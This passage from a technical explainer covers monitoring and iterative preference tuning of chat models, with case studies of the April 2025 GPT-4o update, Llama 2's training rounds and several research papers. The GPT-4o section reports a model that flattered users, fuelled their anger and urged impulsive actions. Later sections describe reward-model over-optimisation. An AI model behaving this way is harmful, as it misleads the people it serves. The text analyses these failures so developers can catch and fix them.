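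Developers can learn more from the fixed prompts by running them through the product and also directly on the model, without the product's instructions. If only the product's results get worse, the likely cause is the system prompt or another product feature. If both get worse although nobody has changed the weights, developers should check the software that runs the model. If neither gets worse but users are less satisfied, their requests or expectations have probably changed. The judge that marks the answers can also change when its provider updates it, so developers should have it re-mark some saved answers each time.

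The overall rate of dissatisfaction can hide a serious fault. Suppose developers sample 5,000 conversations a week and users are dissatisfied in 12% of them, until a new fault doubles the rate to 24% for a tenth of users. The overall rate rises by 1.2 points to 13.2%, which is within the margin of error of about 1.3 points for comparing two weeks. Among the 500 sampled conversations from affected users, the rate rises by 12 points, which is well outside the margin of about 5.

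The developers should therefore break the sample down by type of request, language, product feature and software version. As with release tests, they should check any alarm against a new sample before they act.

### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

In April 2025, monitoring caught a serious fault in an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model, within days of the update's release. Evaluations had missed that the update made the model much too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

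For each update, OpenAI tests many small changes to training separately and then combines them in one model. Training begins with SFT on answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows, with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update changed how OpenAI used feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

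OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. For example, if the main signal takes 0.5 points off a flattering answer and each of two new signals adds 0.3, the answer loses 0.2 points overall with one new signal but gains 0.1 with both. Training then starts to encourage flattery.

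The model generally did well on the standard tests, which covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results, people seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name flattery as the problem. The company had no release test for flattery, although its researchers were studying related behaviour.

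OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results from users. It released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the service had to stay stable.

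OpenAI then changed its release process. Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release even when the A/B test looks good, and testers' impressions carry more weight. OpenAI added tests for flattery and planned to let some users opt in to an early trial. It also promised to announce even small updates, because it had not expected this one to be noticeable and had told users little about it.

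### What user approval rewards

A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer at the time. Someone whose risky plan the model has praised may give a thumbs-up and discover the problem weeks later, or never connect it to the model's answer. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against this because its measures included the same kind of thumbs ratings that training had rewarded, so it was not independent of the training signal.

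OpenAI concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help, but long-term satisfaction is harder to measure, because developers have to wait for the result and people keep using a product for many reasons besides good answers. Thumbs ratings are riskier as a training target, but they are still useful for finding failures, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

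The case is only indirect evidence about SFT on selected answers, because OpenAI used the new ratings in reinforcement learning and published no figures for how much each change contributed. A preference model trained on the same ratings would probably also choose agreeable answers, but fine-tuning on one round of answers selected from a few candidates would usually change the tuned model less than reinforcement learning would.

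### Llama 2's five versions

Llama 2 is the best-documented example of repeated selection and fine-tuning in a major chat model. Touvron and colleagues at Meta used preference data to train five successive versions, V1 to V5. They used only rejection-sampling fine-tuning until V4, and after that they also applied PPO to the fine-tuned model before generating the next candidates.

Meta had people compare answers in weekly batches and eventually collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. Before each new round of tuning, it collected comparisons of the latest model's answers, because a preference model can quickly become less accurate on answers unlike those it was trained on. Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch so it could test the preference models on both current and older answers.

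The main failure came from the choice of training answers. Up to V3, Meta trained each version only on answers from the version before it. V3 was better overall but worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the top-scoring answers from all earlier versions to the training data. It reports that this considerably improved performance and fixed the problem, but gives no figures.

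Meta did not establish the cause. One likely contributor is that each version started again from the base model, so it could keep an earlier version's skills only if the training data included examples of them. If few of V2's selected answers were good poems, V3 had few examples to learn from, even if V1 could rhyme well.

Meta checked its progress in four ways:

- The latest preference model scored each experimental version, which was cheap enough to do often.
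- A more general preference model, trained on public comparisons, scored them too. It showed no sign that the main scores were drifting away from people's preferences.
- GPT-4 compared the answers with ChatGPT's and preferred the latest version more than 60% of the time, a smaller lead than Meta's own preference models gave it.
- People rated the major versions. On about 4,000 prompts, with three raters each, the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT and tied 31.5%. Without the ties, that is a win rate of about 53%.

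The second preference model was only partly independent, because Meta had also used public comparisons to train its main ones. The human ratings covered no coding or reasoning prompts. People noticed the loss of rhyming by reading the answers.

Meta also compared versions using the judgments it was already collecting to train its preference model. For the next batch of comparisons, it took answers from both the old and the new model, so it could see which version people preferred.

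### Pooling data and restarting from the base

Meta did not test its choices separately, but Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did, with much smaller models, in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter language model and used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" preference model in place of people. In each of four rounds, the latest language model answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the gold model chose the better answer. The researchers then trained a small preference model on these choices and used PPO to train the language model against it. They repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

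| Decision in each round | Options tested | Result after four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the preference model | The latest, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | All of them worked best |
| How to use earlier preference models | Ignore them, average their scores, take the lowest score, or average their weights | Little difference with the smallest preference models |
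| Where the language model starts | The original SFT model, the latest model, or a point between earlier ones | The original SFT model was the most reliable |

The gap between the small model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round, but most of the improvement came in the first three. Some over-optimisation remained under every option. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance.

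Pooling the comparisons helped mainly because it gave the preference model more data. By the fourth round, pooling provided 4,000 comparisons, while the other two options still provided 1,000. A mixed sample of 1,000 was only slightly better than the latest 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, so extra data was especially valuable here. A developer who already has 100,000 comparisons would probably gain less from pooling. Pooling still requires little beyond longer training, and Meta also trained each round's preference model for Llama 3 on all the comparisons it had.

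Continuing from the latest model was risky because later rounds did not repair earlier damage. When the model over-optimised in the second round, its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, which gave later training less to learn from. Starting from a point between the latest model and the one the previous round started from gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover. In Roe and colleagues' experiments, repeated DPO from the latest model also amplified unwanted traits.

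These experiments used reinforcement learning, which usually changes a model more than one round of SFT on selected answers does. The gold model's preferences also never changed, unlike those of real users. The results therefore support restarting as a cautious default, but they don't show how much worse continuing would be in an SFT pipeline. Meta's experience with rhyming shows that a developer who restarts has to keep the best answers from earlier rounds as well as the comparisons.

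### Keeping the preference model up to date

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why a preference model goes out of date. The preference model is trained to find the best fit to comparisons of the old model's answers. If it cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the best fit for the new model's answers will be different. No number of extra comparisons of old answers will solve this.

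Developers can check how well the preference model still matches human judgment by having people compare 1,000 pairs of answers from the current model. Suppose the preference model agrees with people on 68% of the old pairs and 56% of the new ones. The 12-point fall is well outside the margin of error of about 4 points. But the new answers may be closer in quality and so harder to rank. If two people also agree with each other less often on the new pairs, part of the fall comes from the pairs being harder to rank.

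The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain. Ackermann and colleagues tried to avoid that cost by giving more weight to old comparisons whose answers the new model is likely to write. In its basic form, the weight for a pair of answers A and B is

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(A \mid x)\; p_{\text{new}}(B \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(A \mid x)\; p_{\text{old}}(B \mid x)}$$

If the new model is twice as likely as the old one to write A and three times as likely to write B, the pair gets a weight of six. The ratios for long answers can be enormous, and a few pairs would then dominate training. The researchers therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a billion into about 1.02.

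A test of the method on summarisation used a 1-billion-parameter model, with a gold preference model as the judge. The trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time when the preference model was updated twice during training.

Much of that gain may come from the method's change to the KL penalty, which limits movement from the previous stage's model instead of the original one. In a separate experiment with one run per method, PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only the new penalty scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 71.7%. The penalty alone therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement. Reweighting takes few enough resources to try when new labels are unavailable, but new comparisons of current answers are more dependable.

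### Learning from dissatisfied users

A released model keeps producing failures. Wang and colleagues studied 88,920 real ChatGPT conversations that GPT-4 had labelled for signs of satisfaction. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 12% of them and satisfaction in 5%. In 491 conversations, a dissatisfied user became satisfied after the model revised its answer.

Their method, DRIFT, first trains a model on those 491 cases. It then pairs each answer that displeased a user, as the rejected answer, with a new reply as the chosen one. The current model writes this reply after seeing the user's complaint and an instruction to improve. DRIFT trains the model on these pairs with DPO, then uses the improved model to write new replies for the next round. Nobody checks that the new reply is better, so the method assumes it usually is.

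The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. WildBench measures how well a model answers difficult requests from real users. The length-controlled figure for AlpacaEval 2 corrects for judges' preference for long answers.

| Stage | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| After the 491 revised cases | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
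| After two rounds of DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

The main rounds improved the WildBench score by 2.6 points. They also raised the ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 4 points but the length-controlled win rate by less than 1, so longer answers probably explain most of the gain on that benchmark. In a five-round run, the WildBench score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and then fell to 51.2. Wang and colleagues found no increase in toxic answers or in successful attempts to bypass the model's safety training.

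Training towards the answers that had satisfied users worked much worse. SPIN, a method that used these as the chosen answers, lowered the WildBench score from 48.7 to 37.9 in two rounds. The answers came from older ChatGPT models, and Wang and colleagues think that training on a fixed set held the model back.

DRIFT needs DPO or a similar method, because ordinary SFT cannot learn from a rejected answer. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier project that used SFT on improved answers to such complaints. That training helped somewhat on short tasks but did little for WildBench's harder ones. In an SFT pipeline, the complaints may be more useful as a source of prompts. Developers can generate new candidates for each prompt and use a preference model or verifier to choose among them.

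Developers also need to remove complaints about good answers. Users may object to a correct fact or a justified refusal, and training against those answers would teach the model to give in. Complaints also would not have revealed all of GPT-4o's flattery, because many of the people it flattered were satisfied.

### Merging earlier versions

Developers can also combine several versions by averaging their weights. For versions with weights θ₀, θ₁ and so on, the merged model is

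$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \sum_t \alpha_t\, \theta_t$$

where the shares α add up to 1. Merging needs no new training data, and the merged model costs no more to run than one version. Earlier versions may preserve abilities that later ones have lost.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) merged models to make repeated DPO more stable. DPO compares the model in training with a fixed reference model, usually the one from the previous round. They replaced that reference with a merged model, using preference data to learn how much each model should contribute to the merge. They tested this on Llama 3.2-3B and reversed 10% of the preference labels to imitate human mistakes. GPT-4.1-nano compared each version's answers with those of the original SFT model.

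| Reference model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% |
| Equal average of earlier versions | – | 62.4% | 63.7% |
| Learned average of earlier versions | 56.8% | 62.9% | 68.4% |

Without reversed labels, ordinary DPO kept improving and reached 63.9% in the third round, so wrong labels explain its decline in the main test. The learned average still did better, at 70.8%. When half the labels were wrong, neither method beat the original model by more than about a point in the third round.

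The experiment covers three rounds with one small model. The researchers seem to have chosen a setting for the merge using the same win rates they report, which would make 68.4% slightly too high. They used the merged model only as the reference, and the model they evaluated came from the last round of DPO. For Llama 3, Meta did average the trained models themselves, combining versions that used different data or settings. An SFT developer can try averaging the last two versions in an afternoon, but has to test the result like any other new model.

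### Choosing what to do

Before retraining, developers should use the fixed prompts to check whether the product or the model is at fault. A product fault needs a change to the instructions or software. If the model is at fault, they have four main options. Below, "base" means the checkpoint from before the first round of tuning on preferences.

| Action | When to choose it | Main cost | Check afterwards |
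|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | The fault is serious or widespread, and the previous version does not have it | About a day, and the loss of the new version's improvements | The fault becomes less common in real conversations |
| Patch the data | One skill or habit has got worse, and the preference model still ranks such answers well | Part of a round, with new candidates only for the affected prompts | The fault is gone on new prompts, and other skills have not fallen |
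| Refresh the preference model | It agrees with people much less on current answers than on old ones | A few thousand new comparisons, then another round of selection and training | It agrees with people on new pairs, and people prefer the retrained model |
| Rebuild from the base | Two patches have failed, several skills are falling, or variety shrinks every round | Retraining on the best data from all rounds | The new model passes every release test against the version in use |

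Developers can roll back quickly only if they have saved the old weights together with the system prompt and software settings used with them. Changing the system prompt is even faster, and OpenAI did this while it prepared its rollback. But the line that harmed Claude Code was also a small change to a system prompt, so developers need to run even an emergency change through the fixed tests.

Patching usually takes much less compute than a full round. Generating 16 candidates of 500 tokens for 5,000 affected prompts takes 40 million tokens, a tenth of what 50,000 prompts would need. Refreshing the preference model takes longer, because people have to compare the answers.

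This example, which uses invented numbers, shows how these choices fit together. Suppose the fourth version of a chat assistant has stopped asking what people mean when a question is ambiguous. Someone who has been discussing potatoes and eggs asks "How long should I boil it?", and the model confidently gives the time for an egg.

In the weekly sample of 5,000 conversations, 400 contain an ambiguous request. Dissatisfaction among these has risen from 12% to 21%, more than the 5-point margin of error, while the overall rate has risen by only 0.7 points. The developers test the third and fourth versions of the model on 400 ambiguous prompts. The third asks a question or covers the likely meanings in 81% of cases, and the fourth in 62%. The results are the same with and without the product's instructions, so the problem is in the model.

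The fourth version's other improvements are small, so the developers roll it back. A week later, dissatisfaction on ambiguous requests has fallen from 21% to 13%. If it hadn't fallen, they would have had to look for another cause, such as a change in the requests.

Next they look at the training data. Ambiguous prompts made up 6% of the third version's data but only 1% of the fourth's, which came from a new set of prompts. They add the best answers from earlier rounds until the share is back to 6%, and retrain. The patched model handles 70% of the ambiguous prompts well, up from 62% but still below the old version's 81%.

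The developers therefore test the preference model on 500 new pairs of answers to ambiguous requests and 500 to clear ones. It agrees with people on 66% of the pairs for clear requests but only 54% of those for ambiguous ones, where it often scores a confident guess above a clarifying question. More data selected by this preference model would contain the same fault, so the developers collect 3,000 comparisons of current answers, many to ambiguous requests, and retrain the preference model on these and all the earlier comparisons. The retrained model agrees with people on 65% of another set of pairs from ambiguous requests.

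They select the answers again, fine-tune from the same starting checkpoint, and get a model that handles 83% of the ambiguous prompts well. A model that always asks questions would also do well on this test, so the main worry now is that the model asks too many. On 4,000 clear requests, the rate of needless questions has risen from 3% to 3.4%, and the interval excludes a rise of 2 points. The model also passes the other release tests, so they don't need to rebuild from the base.

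The developers add half of the 400 ambiguous prompts to the weekly tests. They write new prompts for the next release decision, because by then they will have tuned the model against the old ones several times.
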